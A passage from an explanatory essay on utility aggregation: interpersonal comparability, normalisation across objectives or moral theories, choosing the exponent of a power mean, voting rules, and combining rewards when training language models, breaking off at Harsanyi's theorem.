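We can therefore multiply C's column by 10, or add 100 to it, without misrepresenting C. The table shows what each rule then picks.

| C's numbers | Largest sum | Largest product | Largest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | W (210) | X (104,400) | Y (40) |
| Multiplied by 10 | Y (480) | X (1,044,000) | W (100) |
| Increased by 100 | W (310) | W (1,100,000) | W (100) |

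Summing the numbers requires comparable units. Adding 100 to C's numbers raises every option's sum by 100 and leaves their ranking unchanged, but multiplying C's numbers by 10 makes C's gains and losses count ten times as much.

The geometric mean needs a meaningful zero because it depends on ratios, which change when the zero moves. C's numbers for X and W are 29 and 10, a ratio of 2.9, but adding 100 to both reduces the ratio to 1.17. Multiplying C's numbers by 10 doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every product by 10. This invariance to scale also serves as an axiom for choosing the exponent.

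The minimum needs both, because it compares C's level with A's, but the differences between utilities don't have to be meaningful. If we replace everyone's utilities with their logarithms, the minimum still picks Y. The sum switches from W to X, because adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the original numbers.

According to Morreau and Weymark's *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (2016), the sum requires comparable gains and losses, the minimum requires comparable levels, and the Atkinson class, which includes the power means with exponents below 1, requires comparable ratios. So for most exponents, we can change everyone's unit together but cannot move the zero.

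### What follows from each kind of comparison

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, turned these requirements into formal conditions. Each condition lists the changes to the agents' numbers that must leave the group's ranking as it was. The more changes a condition lists, the less information the rule may use.

| Condition | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What agents can compare |
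|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | a separate increasing transformation for each agent | nothing |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | a separate zero and unit for each agent | nothing |
| Individual units | a separate unit for each agent and one shift of zero for all | nothing, despite appearances |
| Individual origins | a separate zero for each agent and one change of unit for all | gains and losses |
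| Co-ordinal | one increasing transformation for all | levels |
| Co-cardinal | one change of zero and unit for all | levels, gains and losses |

Under any of the first three conditions, Arrow's result holds, so a rule that meets his other requirements makes one agent a dictator. Cardinal numbers alone don't help, because changing the zero and unit can turn C's 10 and 29 into any other two numbers in the same order. Measuring the strength of C's preference between W and X requires comparing them with a third option, which independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out.

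The condition with individual units does not preserve a common zero, although it seems to. Using only permitted changes, we can divide C's numbers by 101, add 1 to everyone's, multiply C's by 101, and subtract 1 from everyone's. This leaves A's and B's numbers unchanged but raises all of C's by 100. The geometric mean avoids this problem because it requires positive utilities and does not allow the common shift. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) points out that a zero nobody may move is itself information shared between agents.

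If we can compare only gains and losses across agents, and the rule must treat all agents alike, the sum is the only rule left. Suppose two agents get (10, 40) from one option and (20, 30) from another. We can shift each agent's zero point separately, so we can subtract 10 from the first agent's utilities and 30 from the second's, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These are the same numbers in a different order, so the rule must be indifferent between the options. The same steps work for any two options with equal sums.

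If we can compare agents' levels but not their gains, similar assumptions lead to leximin. We also have to assume that agents who are indifferent among all the options don't affect the ranking, and exclude the reverse rule, which favours the best-off. The sum satisfies these extra assumptions too, so d'Aspremont and Gevers attribute the whole disagreement between the rules to which comparisons we can make. But they doubt that anyone could make one kind of comparison without the other. If we can make both, these theorems don't determine whether to use the sum or leximin.

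### Whether the comparisons are possible

People compare one another's welfare all the time. A planner who has only each person's separate ranking can't make such comparisons, and so can't give the usual reason for helping the poor first, which is that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Arrow called such judgments *extended sympathy*, as when someone judges that it is better to be me in this situation than you in that one. Harsanyi went further and argued that people stripped of their personal characteristics would share one underlying preference, which would put everyone on the same scale.

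The main objection is that there is no accepted way to check such judgments. A person's choices show what they prefer, but not whether their gain exceeds someone else's. The theorems don't settle which utilities to treat as comparable. d'Aspremont and Gevers add that an observer must make this choice before applying any rule, and that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about it.

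Comparing moral theories can be even harder. Utilitarianism adds up wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's years of life before adding them up. On both theories, saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, and it seems natural to align the theories on a shared judgment like this.

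If the people are 16 and would each live nine more years, saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64 instead, saving one is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. The exchange rate derived from the shared judgment therefore depends on which pair of people is used.

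A common scale can also hide a change in everyone's welfare. In an example from Morreau and Weymark, two people get (40, 70) from one option and (50, 50) from another. A rule might pick the option with the larger sum here, but pick the option that is better for the worse-off person whenever anyone falls below a fixed threshold. If everyone's welfare halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), the rule may rightly switch to the second option. If we then halve the unit of measurement, the numbers return to their original values, and a rule that uses only the numbers must switch back to the first option, although nobody's welfare has changed again. Morreau and Weymark therefore give the rule the scale as well as the numbers.

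### Building a scale from each objective's own numbers

Without an outside basis for comparison, we can set each objective's scale from its own utilities. The minimum, maximum and mean in the table are those of one objective's utilities across the options.

| Method | Rescaled utility | What becomes equal across objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (u − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | the gap between the best and worst options |
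| Variance | (u − mean) / standard deviation | the spread around the mean |
| Mean-max | (u − mean) / (maximum − mean) | the gap between the best option and the average |
| Disagreement point | u − utility if no agreement is reached | the zero, set at the fallback |
| Normalised p-mean | u / utility of receiving every item | the value of the whole collection |

In the example, range normalisation gives these scores for both A and B: 1 for W, 0.33 for X, 0.17 for Z and 0 for Y. C's scores are 0 for W, 0.63 for X, 0.5 for Z and 1 for Y. W still has the highest sum, at 2 against 1.3 for X. However, X now has the highest minimum instead of Y, because W and Y are each the worst option for at least one agent and so have a minimum of zero.

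Range normalisation gives each person's worst option a score of zero, so any option that somebody ranks last has a geometric mean of zero, even if that person barely minds it. If every option is somebody's worst, all the geometric means are zero and the rule can't choose between them. Variance and mean-max normalisation produce negative numbers, so we can't apply the geometric mean to them.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation as a way to treat moral theories equally. Sen had already objected to the same idea in social choice, arguing that other scales are just as symmetrical. MacAskill and colleagues show that its results can be extreme when the range covers all conceivable decisions. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved.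 Range normalisation makes one lie as bad as the agony of 10 billion people. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were far smaller.

Mean-max normalisation gives more influence to objectives that rate most options highly and a few very badly. If one objective rates ten of eleven options equally and the eleventh lower, the gap between its best and worst ratings is 11 after rescaling. If another rates ten equally and the eleventh higher, its gap is 1.1. One can defend the difference, since the first objective rules out one option and the second would rule out ten. But it means that an objective and its reverse get different amounts of influence.

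Variance normalisation treats an objective and its reverse alike. MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments that it also gives every theory equal influence. In the first, they treat each theory's utilities as a point in space, with one axis per option. A theory that rates all options the same has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such point. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation. In the example, A's standard deviation is 22.8 and C's is 10.7, so before normalisation A has about twice C's influence.

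The second argument assumes complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided among the theories. It requires that a tiny increase in any theory's credence improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. Only variance normalisation meets this requirement.

Andrew Sepielli replied to Lockhart that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories that can be compared. They recommend variance normalisation only where there is no fact about how two theories compare, and they treat it as a way to decide rather than a discovery about the theories.

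**Dependence on the other options.** Adding an option that everyone ranks last can change the winner. Suppose we add V, which gives A and B −100 each and C 9. This stretches A's and B's ranges from 60 to 200 but C's only from 30 to 31, so the normalised differences between the other options shrink much more for A and B than for C. The range-normalised sums become 2.03 for W, 2.25 for X, 2.40 for Y and 2.02 for Z, so the winner changes from W to Y. The same change happens under variance and mean-max normalisation.

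All three normalisations discard the original zeros and units, so Arrow's result applies to them. Summing after any of them respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. A better formula of the same kind would still have this problem.

We could instead normalise over every conceivable option, which would keep the scale fixed across decisions. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that the objection is much weaker if the set contains an outcome that is the worst imaginable for everyone. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer using only the available options, because nobody knows how a theory's verdicts are distributed over all possible options.

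Variance and mean-max normalisation also depend on how we count options. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. If we split one option into two versions with no morally relevant difference, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need rescaling. They propose giving each option a size and dividing that size between the versions when an option is split. This keeps the variance stable, but somebody has to choose the sizes.

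**Exaggerated reports.** Without normalisation, C could get Y by reporting numbers ten times as large. Normalisation prevents this, but agents can still gain by misreporting in other ways. With V on the list and range normalisation in use, A can claim that X, Y and Z are all as bad as V. Y's sum then falls from 2.40 to 1.70 while W's stays at 2.03, so W, A's favourite, wins.

The same false report also works under variance normalisation, raising W to 1.96 and reducing Y to 1.12, even though exaggeration increases the spread and so shrinks the rescaled numbers. The problem doesn't arise among moral theories, because the decision-maker supplies their preferences herself and would only be deceiving herself by distorting them. Designers of systems that collect preferences from people do need to consider it.

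**Disagreement points.** Nash's bargaining solution subtracts each agent's fallback, which is what the agent would get without an agreement, and then multiplies the gains. It needs neither comparable units nor a shared zero, and adding V doesn't change the result. But the result depends heavily on the fallbacks. If they are all zero, X wins as before. If A and B each have a fallback of 20, W beats X by 64,000 to 46,400. If only C has a fallback, worth 22, C would refuse W, and Y beats X by 28,800 to 25,200.

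An agent therefore benefits from being able to walk away. This may describe bargaining accurately, but it is a doubtful basis for ethics. The method also doesn't rank options that leave an agent below their fallback, and it isn't clear what failing to agree would mean for moral theories.

*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) considers how to divide items among agents. Suppose one agent values each of ten goods at 1 and another values each at a billion. Maximising the sum of their utilities gives everything to the second agent, while maximising the minimum gives nine goods to the first. Maximising the geometric mean gives them five each. If we first divide each agent's utility by their value for all ten goods, every p-mean with an exponent below 1 gives them five each. At exponent 1 all divisions tie, so normalisation removes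 the sum's bias towards the second agent but doesn't make it favour an equal split.

Eckart and colleagues prove that when goods can be divided into fractions, any exponent of 0 or less gives each of n agents at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole. Positive exponents can break this guarantee. With a negative exponent, one agent may still prefer another's share, but an exponent of 0 prevents this. When two agents share indivisible goods, an exponent of 0 or less ensures that removing one good from the preferred share would end any such envy. With three or more agents and a negative exponent, even a weaker guarantee fails.

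The method relies on two natural reference points, receiving everything and receiving nothing. The options W, X, Y and Z have neither. We could instead divide each agent's values by the value of its best available option. X would then have the highest minimum, but we would still have to justify where we put the zero.

### Duplicated objectives

Even with a common scale, the result can depend on how we count the objectives. A and B have identical utilities, so one could argue that they are a single objective entered twice. At exponent −1, X beats Y by 44.2 to 40 if we count all three agents separately. If we merge A and B, Y beats X by 40 to 39.1.

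| Rule | A, B and C separate | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | W | W |
| Geometric mean | X | X |
| Power mean, exponent −1 | X | Y |
| Minimum | Y | Y |

Duplicates don't change the minimum, because a second copy of a number is never lower than the first. They do change the arithmetic and geometric means, but merging A and B doesn't change which option those means pick here. If we enter C several times instead, Y wins once there are two copies at exponent −1, three with the geometric mean, or five with the arithmetic mean. Normalisation doesn't remove the effect. After range normalisation, the sum picks W when A and B are separate, but W and Y tie when we merge them.

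We can fix this by giving each objective a weight and dividing that weight when we split the objective. Two copies, each with half the weight, together contribute exactly as much to any power mean as the original did. Where the weights come from depends on what the objectives are.

If A and B are people, each deserves consideration even when they agree, and merging them would halve their combined influence just because they want the same thing. If they are moral theories, each one's weight is the decision-maker's credence in it, so splitting a theory into two versions shouldn't raise its total weight.

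A rule that ignores this total can go wrong. *My Favourite Theory*, for instance, tells the decision-maker to follow whichever theory has the most credence. A theory with 40% credence then loses to one with 30% if we describe the first as two versions with 20% each. MacAskill and colleagues count this among their reasons for rejecting the rule. They solve the similar problem for options by assigning each option a size, but see no way to repair this rule by doing the same for theories.

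One decision-maker's separate criteria are the hardest case, because neither people nor credences determine how many objectives to count. Two measures of the same quality, such as two survey questions about whether an answer was useful, give that quality double weight unless the two share a single weight. One check is to merge objectives that nearly always agree, split those that combine several concerns, and see whether the winner changes. If it does, the outcome depends on how the objectives were divided, and whoever listed them has to justify their number as well as their scale.

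## Choosing the exponent of the power mean

Once the objectives share a scale and have weights, we still have to choose how to average them. The power mean is one of several families of averages, so we have to justify using it and also choose its exponent p.

### Why a power mean

Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, proves that weighted power means are the only averages of non-negative utilities that meet these conditions:

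- Monotonicity: when all utilities are positive, raising one of them raises the average.
- Symmetry: only the agents' utilities and weights matter, not their names, and dividing an agent's weight between two copies changes nothing.
- Continuity: the average never jumps when utilities change slightly.
- Separability: if an agent gets the same utility from two options, the level of that utility doesn't affect how the two options rank.
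- Common scale: multiplying everyone's utilities by a positive number multiplies the average by that number.
- Unit: if everyone's utility is 1, so is the average.

Separability, monotonicity, symmetry and continuity together imply that we can rank options by a sum Σ wᵢ f(uᵢ), where wᵢ is an agent's weight and f is the same increasing function for everyone. The additive form comes mainly from separability. The economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman established results of this type in 1959 and 1968.

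The common-scale condition then fixes the form of f. With equal weights, a small gain for agent i makes up for a loss to agent j that is f′(uᵢ)/f′(uⱼ) times as large, where f′ is the slope of f. Multiplying all utilities by the same number must leave the ranking, and therefore this rate, unchanged. The rate can then depend only on uᵢ/uⱼ, and the only continuous slopes with that property are powers of u. Writing the power as p − 1 and integrating gives f(u) = u^p/p, or log u when p is 0. Applying the inverse of f to the average gives the power mean.

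These conditions allow any finite exponent, but the *transfer principle* restricts it to 1 or below. In its usual form, due to Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, the principle holds that moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never makes things worse, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse which of them is better off. A small transfer changes the sum in proportion to f′(low) − f′(high), which is never negative if p is at most 1. Cousins needs only a weaker version, in which some transfer from the best-off agent to the worst-off doesn't make things worse. Given the other conditions, the two versions are equivalent.

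Each of the main alternatives to the power mean violates one of the conditions. The generalised Gini function, which weights utilities by their position from worst to best, violates separability. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows that it satisfies Pareto dominance, symmetry and the transfer principle. To see how separability fails, suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one option gives two agents 10 and 60, and another gives them 20 and 35. If a third agent gets 5 either way, the second option wins by 12.5 to 12. If the third agent gets 100 either way, the first wins by 34 to 32.5. The third agent is indifferent between the options, but that agent's utility changes the other two agents' positions and therefore their weights. Anyone who thinks that relative position matters morally may welcome this.

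The minimum violates monotonicity because it ignores gains to everyone except the worst-off agent. Leximin restores monotonicity by breaking ties with the next-worst utility, but it is not continuous. It ranks (90, 90, 40) above (50, 50, 40), but ranks (90, 90, 39.99) below (50, 50, 40). Any drop in the third agent's utility below 40, however small, outweighs gains of 40 for each of the other two.

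*Soft maximin* is a smooth approximation to the minimum. In one common form, it ranks options by the sum of −e^(−βu) over the agents, where a larger β gives more weight to low utilities. It violates the common-scale condition, because multiplying all the utilities by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. In the running example, it picks W at β = 0.01, X at 0.05 and Y at 0.1, so at β = 0.01 this change of units would switch the winner from W to Y. However, soft maximin works with negative utilities, and adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the ranking. It therefore suits objectives with a meaningful unit but no meaningful zero, while the power mean suits the opposite case.

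### What the exponent controls

With equal weights, a small gain for agent i offsets a loss to agent j that is (uᵢ/uⱼ)^(p−1) times as large. The table shows how much A could lose per unit gained by C without lowering the mean. The rates apply to small changes.

| Exponent | Under W (C has 10, A has 100) | Under X (C has 29, A has 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.1 |
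| −1 | 100 | 4.3 |
| −2 | 1,000 | 8.9 |
| −3 | 10,000 | 18.3 |

At exponent −3, a gain of 0.0001 for C under W makes up for a loss of about 1 for A. This trade-off rate depends on how unequal the two agents' utilities are, so an exponent that seems moderate when they differ by a factor of two can be extreme when they differ by a factor of ten. Under Y, where everyone has 40, the rate is 1 for any exponent.

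Here are the power means of the three undominated options.

| Exponent | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **70** | 49.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | **59.6** | 48.4 | 40 |
| 0.1 | **49.2** | 47.4 | 40 |
| 0 | 46.4 | **47.1** | 40 |
| −1 | 25 | **44.2** | 40 |
| −2 | 17.1 | **41.5** | 40 |
| −3 | 14.4 | 39.1 | **40** |

W wins when the exponent p is above about 0.03, X wins from there down to about −2.59, and Y wins below that. The means change smoothly with p, but as p falls past 0.03 the winner switches from W to X, and A and B lose 40 each while C gains 19. The geometric mean (p = 0) is very close to this boundary, which is why raising C's utility for W from 10 to 11 was enough to change the winner under the geometric mean. That correction moves the boundary only from 0.03 to −0.04, so it doesn't change the winner at an exponent of 0.5 or −1.

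Authors who write about inequality often use 1 − p as the parameter and call it *inequality aversion*. It is 0 for the sum, 1 for the product and infinite for the minimum. When p is negative, u^p gets smaller as u grows, so we must either minimise Σ u^p or divide it by p before maximising. The formula printed in *Intuitions of Compromise* omits this divisor, so maximising it at p = −1 (an inequality aversion of 2) would pick W, which has by far the lowest power mean of the three.

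### Near zero, below zero and above 1

At exponents of 0 or below, an agent with zero utility can veto an option, which Cousins describes as a kind of minority rule.

A subtler problem is that the mean becomes very sensitive to errors in measuring small positive utilities. For exponents from 0 up to but not including 1, the slope of the mean with respect to one agent's utility grows without limit as that utility approaches zero. For negative exponents the slope stays finite, but it can be very large when the exponent is close to 0. With three equally weighted agents, the slope approaches 3 for an exponent of −1 and 59,049 for an exponent of −0.1.

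Cousins demonstrates the effect in a simulation with two groups. The majority has two-thirds of the weight and an average utility of 0.999, and the minority has an average utility of 0.001. The simulation estimates each average from 100 noisy samples and then computes the power mean. The results vary most when the exponent is close to 0. Each group's estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. Overestimating the minority's utility by that much raises the geometric mean (exponent 0) from 0.10 to 0.31, but raises the arithmetic mean (exponent 1) by only 0.01.

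In the worst case, halving the error of the geometric mean in this example takes 64 times as many samples, compared with four times for the arithmetic mean. Cousins warns that a model trained on such estimates can overfit to the disadvantaged group and then perform badly for it in use. A rule intended to protect the worst-off may therefore fail them if there is little data about them.

Negative utilities cause problems even where their powers are defined. The utilities −10, −10 and 10 have the same product as 10, 10 and 10. At exponent −1, the mean of −10, 20 and 20 requires dividing by zero, because their reciprocals sum to zero. Adding a constant to make all utilities positive can change which option wins, because it moves the zero point.

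If there is a natural best level, we can instead measure each agent's loss from it and minimise the power mean of the losses. The transfer principle then requires an exponent of 1 or *more*, because a larger exponent now gives more weight to the agent with the largest loss. In the example, with losses measured from 100, W wins at exponents 1 and 2, X from 3 to 6, and Y from 7 upwards. Cousins proves that these averages of losses are never oversensitive near zero, which makes them easier to estimate. But the result depends on where we place the best level, just as a power mean of utilities depends on where we place zero.

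Applying an exponent above 1 to utilities rather than losses rewards inequality. With an exponent of 2, utilities of 90 and 0 for two agents score 63.6, while utilities of 50 each score 50, even though their total is larger. As the exponent goes to infinity, the mean approaches the utility of the best-off agent.

A large exponent has another meaning in *ℓp regression*, which merges several value systems by finding the scores closest to all of them. For each option, it chooses the score s that minimises Σ |s − uᵢ|^q. We write q because this exponent applies to disagreements rather than utilities. The best score is the median at q = 1 and the arithmetic mean at q = 2, and it approaches the midpoint between the highest and lowest utilities as q goes to infinity. A larger q gives more weight to the agent furthest from the aggregate, so a very large q seems to serve the same purpose as a very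 negative p.

However, they don't protect the same agent. W's merged score is 100 at q = 1, 70 at q = 2 and 55 as q tends to infinity. X scores 60, 49.7 and 44.5, and Y always scores 40, so W wins in all three cases. Regression limits how far W's merged score can be from the 10 that C gives it, but it isn't designed to stop C from ending up with an option C rates that low.

The median can be useful when a few scores are extreme, and lowering p may then give a worse result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people, and the right room certainly contains one. The left and right rooms score −1 and −2 under a utilitarian theory with 99% credence, and −10,000 and −1,000 under a deontological theory with 1% credence.

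The credence-weighted mean is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the theory with 1% credence determines the choice. The minimum also favours the right room, however small that credence is. The weighted median favours the left room. Szabo and colleagues recommend either this median or a *trimmed mean*, which discards the most extreme scores before averaging. The median sacrifices monotonicity, since halving the deontological theory's penalty for the left room would leave the room's median score unchanged.

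### Exponents in voting and in model training

A group may want to maximise a power mean of its members' utilities but know only how each member ranks the options. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, work out which voting rule does this best on average, assuming that voters draw their utilities independently from a distribution that treats all options alike. With many voters, the best rule for any finite exponent p is a positional one, which gives an option a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. The points for k-th place are the expected value of (u^p − 1)/p, or of log u at p = 0, where u is a voter's utility for their k-th favourite. The rule therefore applies the same transformation to utilities as the power mean, but uses the expected value of each transformed utility given the ranking, because the actual value is unknown.

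Suppose there are three options and utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At p = 1, first, second and third place earn 1, 1/2 and 0 points, which is the Borda count. At p = 0, they earn 1, 2/3 and 0. As p falls further, the points for second place approach those for first, provided that utilities have a positive lower bound, and the limit is the *veto* rule, which counts only how many voters rank an option last. As p rises towards infinity, the points for second place fall towards 0 and the rule becomes *plurality*, which counts only first places.

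In the running example without Z, W wins under the Borda count, as before. With the points for p = 0, W and X tie at 2, and X wins with 3 under the veto rule. Armstrong and Mattei also give an exact rule for the geometric mean when the number of voters is known. For three voters, second place is worth about 0.65, and W wins narrowly. Y has the largest minimum but can't win under any of these rules, because the rankings don't show how little C would get under the other options.

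Armstrong and Mattei also simulate elections with 100 voters and 20 options. No standard rule comes close to the best achievable result in every setting, so a group that always uses one rule, such as the Borda count, loses some welfare at certain exponents. But the Borda count does very well at every exponent when voters and options are points in a cube and voters prefer nearby options. The theorem doesn't cover this setting because the voters aren't independent.

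If voters are independent and a lottery picks the winner with chances proportional to points, plurality is best for every exponent. Plurality with this lottery amounts to following the first choice of a random voter. Such lotteries give voters no reason to misreport their rankings, but they produce much less welfare than the deterministic rules.

Developers of language models often train a model on several rewards, such as scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Combining the rewards with an exponent other than 1 usually means retraining the model whenever the exponent changes. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) avoids this by targeting the set of all reward combinations whose power mean reaches a chosen level. Its algorithm finds the direction from the model's current average rewards to the nearest point in that set, and uses that direction as the weights in an ordinary weighted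 sum of the rewards. It can maximise that sum by combining models already trained on each reward separately. It then updates the direction and repeats.

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, over seven rounds. With p = 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the result was 0.015 from the target. Two methods based on weighted sums were 0.078 and 0.103 away, which is unsurprising because they weren't designed for this exponent. Training directly on the combined reward did much worse, at 1.314. It required replacing negative rewards with zero, and Xiong and Singh suspect this left the model with nothing to learn from, because small improvements to a negative reward had no effect.

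For the minimum, the new method did better than an existing method for raising the lowest reward on harmlessness and helpfulness (a lowest reward of 0.03 against −0.14), but slightly worse on harmlessness and humour (1.10 against 1.15). All of these tests compare algorithms at a fixed exponent, so a developer can't use them to choose the exponent.

### Ways to set the exponent

One approach is to add conditions until few exponents remain. Cousins considers four, and each restricts p as follows.

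| Added condition | Exponents that remain |
|---|---|
| A gain to one agent always counts, even if someone has zero | above 0, up to 1 |
| Some transfer from the best-off to the worst-off is a strict improvement | below 1 |
| The mean approaches zero if any agent's utility does | 0 or below |
| The mean stays finite however much one agent gains | below 0 |

The last condition addresses Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being that gets so much utility from resources that a utilitarian would give it everything. If A and B each have 60 and C's utility grows without limit, the arithmetic and geometric means also grow without limit, but the mean with exponent −1 stays below 90.

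The first and third conditions can't both hold, so someone has to decide whether an agent at zero should be able to block all improvement. Invariance to each agent's unit is stricter than any condition in the table, because it leaves only p = 0. It is attractive when we can't compare units, but it doesn't show that the geometric mean balances agents correctly when we can.

We can also ask people about trade-offs and calculate the exponent from their answers. Suppose someone thinks that one unit for C, who has 10, is worth three units from A, who has 100. Then 10^(1−p) = 3, and p is about 0.52. We can check this with a second question. If the same person thinks that one unit for C at 29 is worth ten from A at 60, p is about −2.2. No single exponent fits both answers, so the person either made a mistake or doesn't think in terms of a power mean.

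*Intuitions of Compromise* asked people to choose between whole options instead. Participants in the United States saw three proposals from a health department, each with different benefits for three equal groups, and picked the "best compromise". In one case, the first proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $51, $1 and $1 for the three groups, the second by $1, $101 and $101, and the third by $51 for each group. The second proposal has the largest sum of benefits, and the third has the largest product.

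When the product and the sum gave different proposals, participants without charts chose the product's in 116 of 216 responses and the sum's in 37. Participants with charts chose the product's in 145 to 165 responses and the sum's in 24 to 38, even when the chart showed the sum as an area. Participants also preferred the product's proposal to the minimum's, and to that of a sum with a penalty for inequality. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When the product and the sum gave the same proposal, participants chose it in 56 of 132 responses without charts and in 85 to 100 with them.

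This is good evidence that the plain sum doesn't capture what people regard as a compromise, but weaker evidence for an exponent of exactly 0. In the example about medical visits, every exponent below about 0.53 selects the same proposal as the product. The word "compromise" may also have made people more likely to choose equal divisions.

The study also asked language models the same questions. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, favoured the product even more than people did. But in the main set of cases where both rules agreed, it mostly chose their shared answer no more often than chance, so its preference for the product may not reflect a consistent method. These models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

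How often the sum and the product disagree depends on the data. They disagreed in 17% of cases with random benefits between 1 and 101, but in only about 0.7% to 1.5% of cases in three existing datasets of moral and social judgments.

Past decisions are another source of evidence about the exponent. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes work on how many decisions it takes to learn a power mean's weights and exponent. We often learn little from one decision. If a planner picked X in the running example, we learn only that the planner's exponent was probably between −2.59 and 0.03. Cases near a boundary are more informative, but a small error in the utilities could also explain the choice in those cases. An exponent learned from past decisions also reproduces the priorities of whoever made them, whether or not those priorities were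 fair.

Finally, we can avoid committing to an exponent by preparing a short list of options that covers all of them. Kim and colleagues call such a list a *portfolio*. It must contain, for every exponent up to 1, a policy whose power mean is at least a fraction α of the best achievable. Their algorithm builds one as follows:

1. Start at the exponent −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of stakeholders. This is low enough that the best policy there is also good enough for every lower exponent, including the minimum.
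2. Find the best policy at the current exponent and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search for a higher exponent up to which this policy stays within the fraction α of the best, by repeatedly halving the interval between the current exponent and 1.
4. Move to that exponent and repeat from step 2 until reaching 1.

The search doesn't need to check every exponent in an interval, because a power mean never falls as its exponent rises. If a policy's score at the lowest exponent is at least α times the best score at the highest, then the policy scores at least α times the best score at every exponent in between.

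The same property limits the size of the portfolio to O(ln κ / ln(1/α)), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders. It holds because each move before the last raises the best achievable score by a factor of at least 1/√α, and that score can rise by a factor of at most κ over the whole range of exponents.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in three settings. The first simulates distributing aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The second uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers by automated voice message and must choose which of them also get a call from a health worker. In the third, a simulated taxi divides its time between four routes. The table shows the lowest fraction of the best score that the largest portfolio in each setting achieves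 at any exponent.

| Setting | Policies in portfolio | Algorithm | Random exponents | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.627 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Much smaller portfolios often did nearly as well. Two policies reached 0.904 for disaster aid and 0.982 for health calls, and three reached 0.97 for the taxi. But larger portfolios weren't always better. Eight taxi policies reached only 0.87, probably because of randomness in the training. In all three settings, the algorithm chose from a fixed set of trained policies, so each fraction is relative to the best policy in that set. A better policy may exist outside it.

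The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. Building the portfolios in the table took 62, 69 and 144 searches for the best policy. A version that needs fewer searches starts with two exponents, a very low one and 1, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the interval that looks worst covered. It reached 0.921, 0.990 and 0.92 with only 5, 7 and 10 searches.

In the running example, a portfolio with α = 0.9 needs W, X and Y. With α = 0.7, X alone is enough, because its power mean is at least 70% of the best at every exponent, while Y's falls as low as 57% and W's as low as 25%. The algorithm would return Y and W instead, since it starts from the best option at a low exponent and doesn't minimise the number of options. A decision-maker who is unsure about p has a good reason to favour X, but someone who is sure that only the total matters would lose 29% of the achievable mean by choosing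 it.

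## Keeping the aggregate coherent under uncertainty

A power mean never ranks outcomes that are certain in a cycle. But most real decisions are choices between risks, and an aggregate that ranks outcomes consistently can still rank gambles badly. It may rank a gamble below the alternative even though every agent prefers the gamble, or reverse its ranking after the lottery is drawn.

### The expected-utility axioms

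The usual standard of coherence under risk is the set of axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states them in a form equivalent to these four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
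- Independence: if p is better than q, then mixing p with some lottery r is better than mixing q with r in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.

Independence is among the most disputed axioms. Because C prefers Y to X, independence requires C to prefer a coin toss between Y and Z to a coin toss between X and Z. The argument is that if the coin gives Z, the choice between X and Y makes no difference, and if it doesn't, Y is better.

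Continuity rules out absolute priorities. For example, a theory with an absolute ban on lying violates continuity because the ban allows no risk of a lie, however small, in exchange for a larger benefit.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi worked out what follows if the aggregate obeys these axioms as well as the agents. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each agent's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms.
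2. The aggregate's preferences obey them too.
3. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregate.

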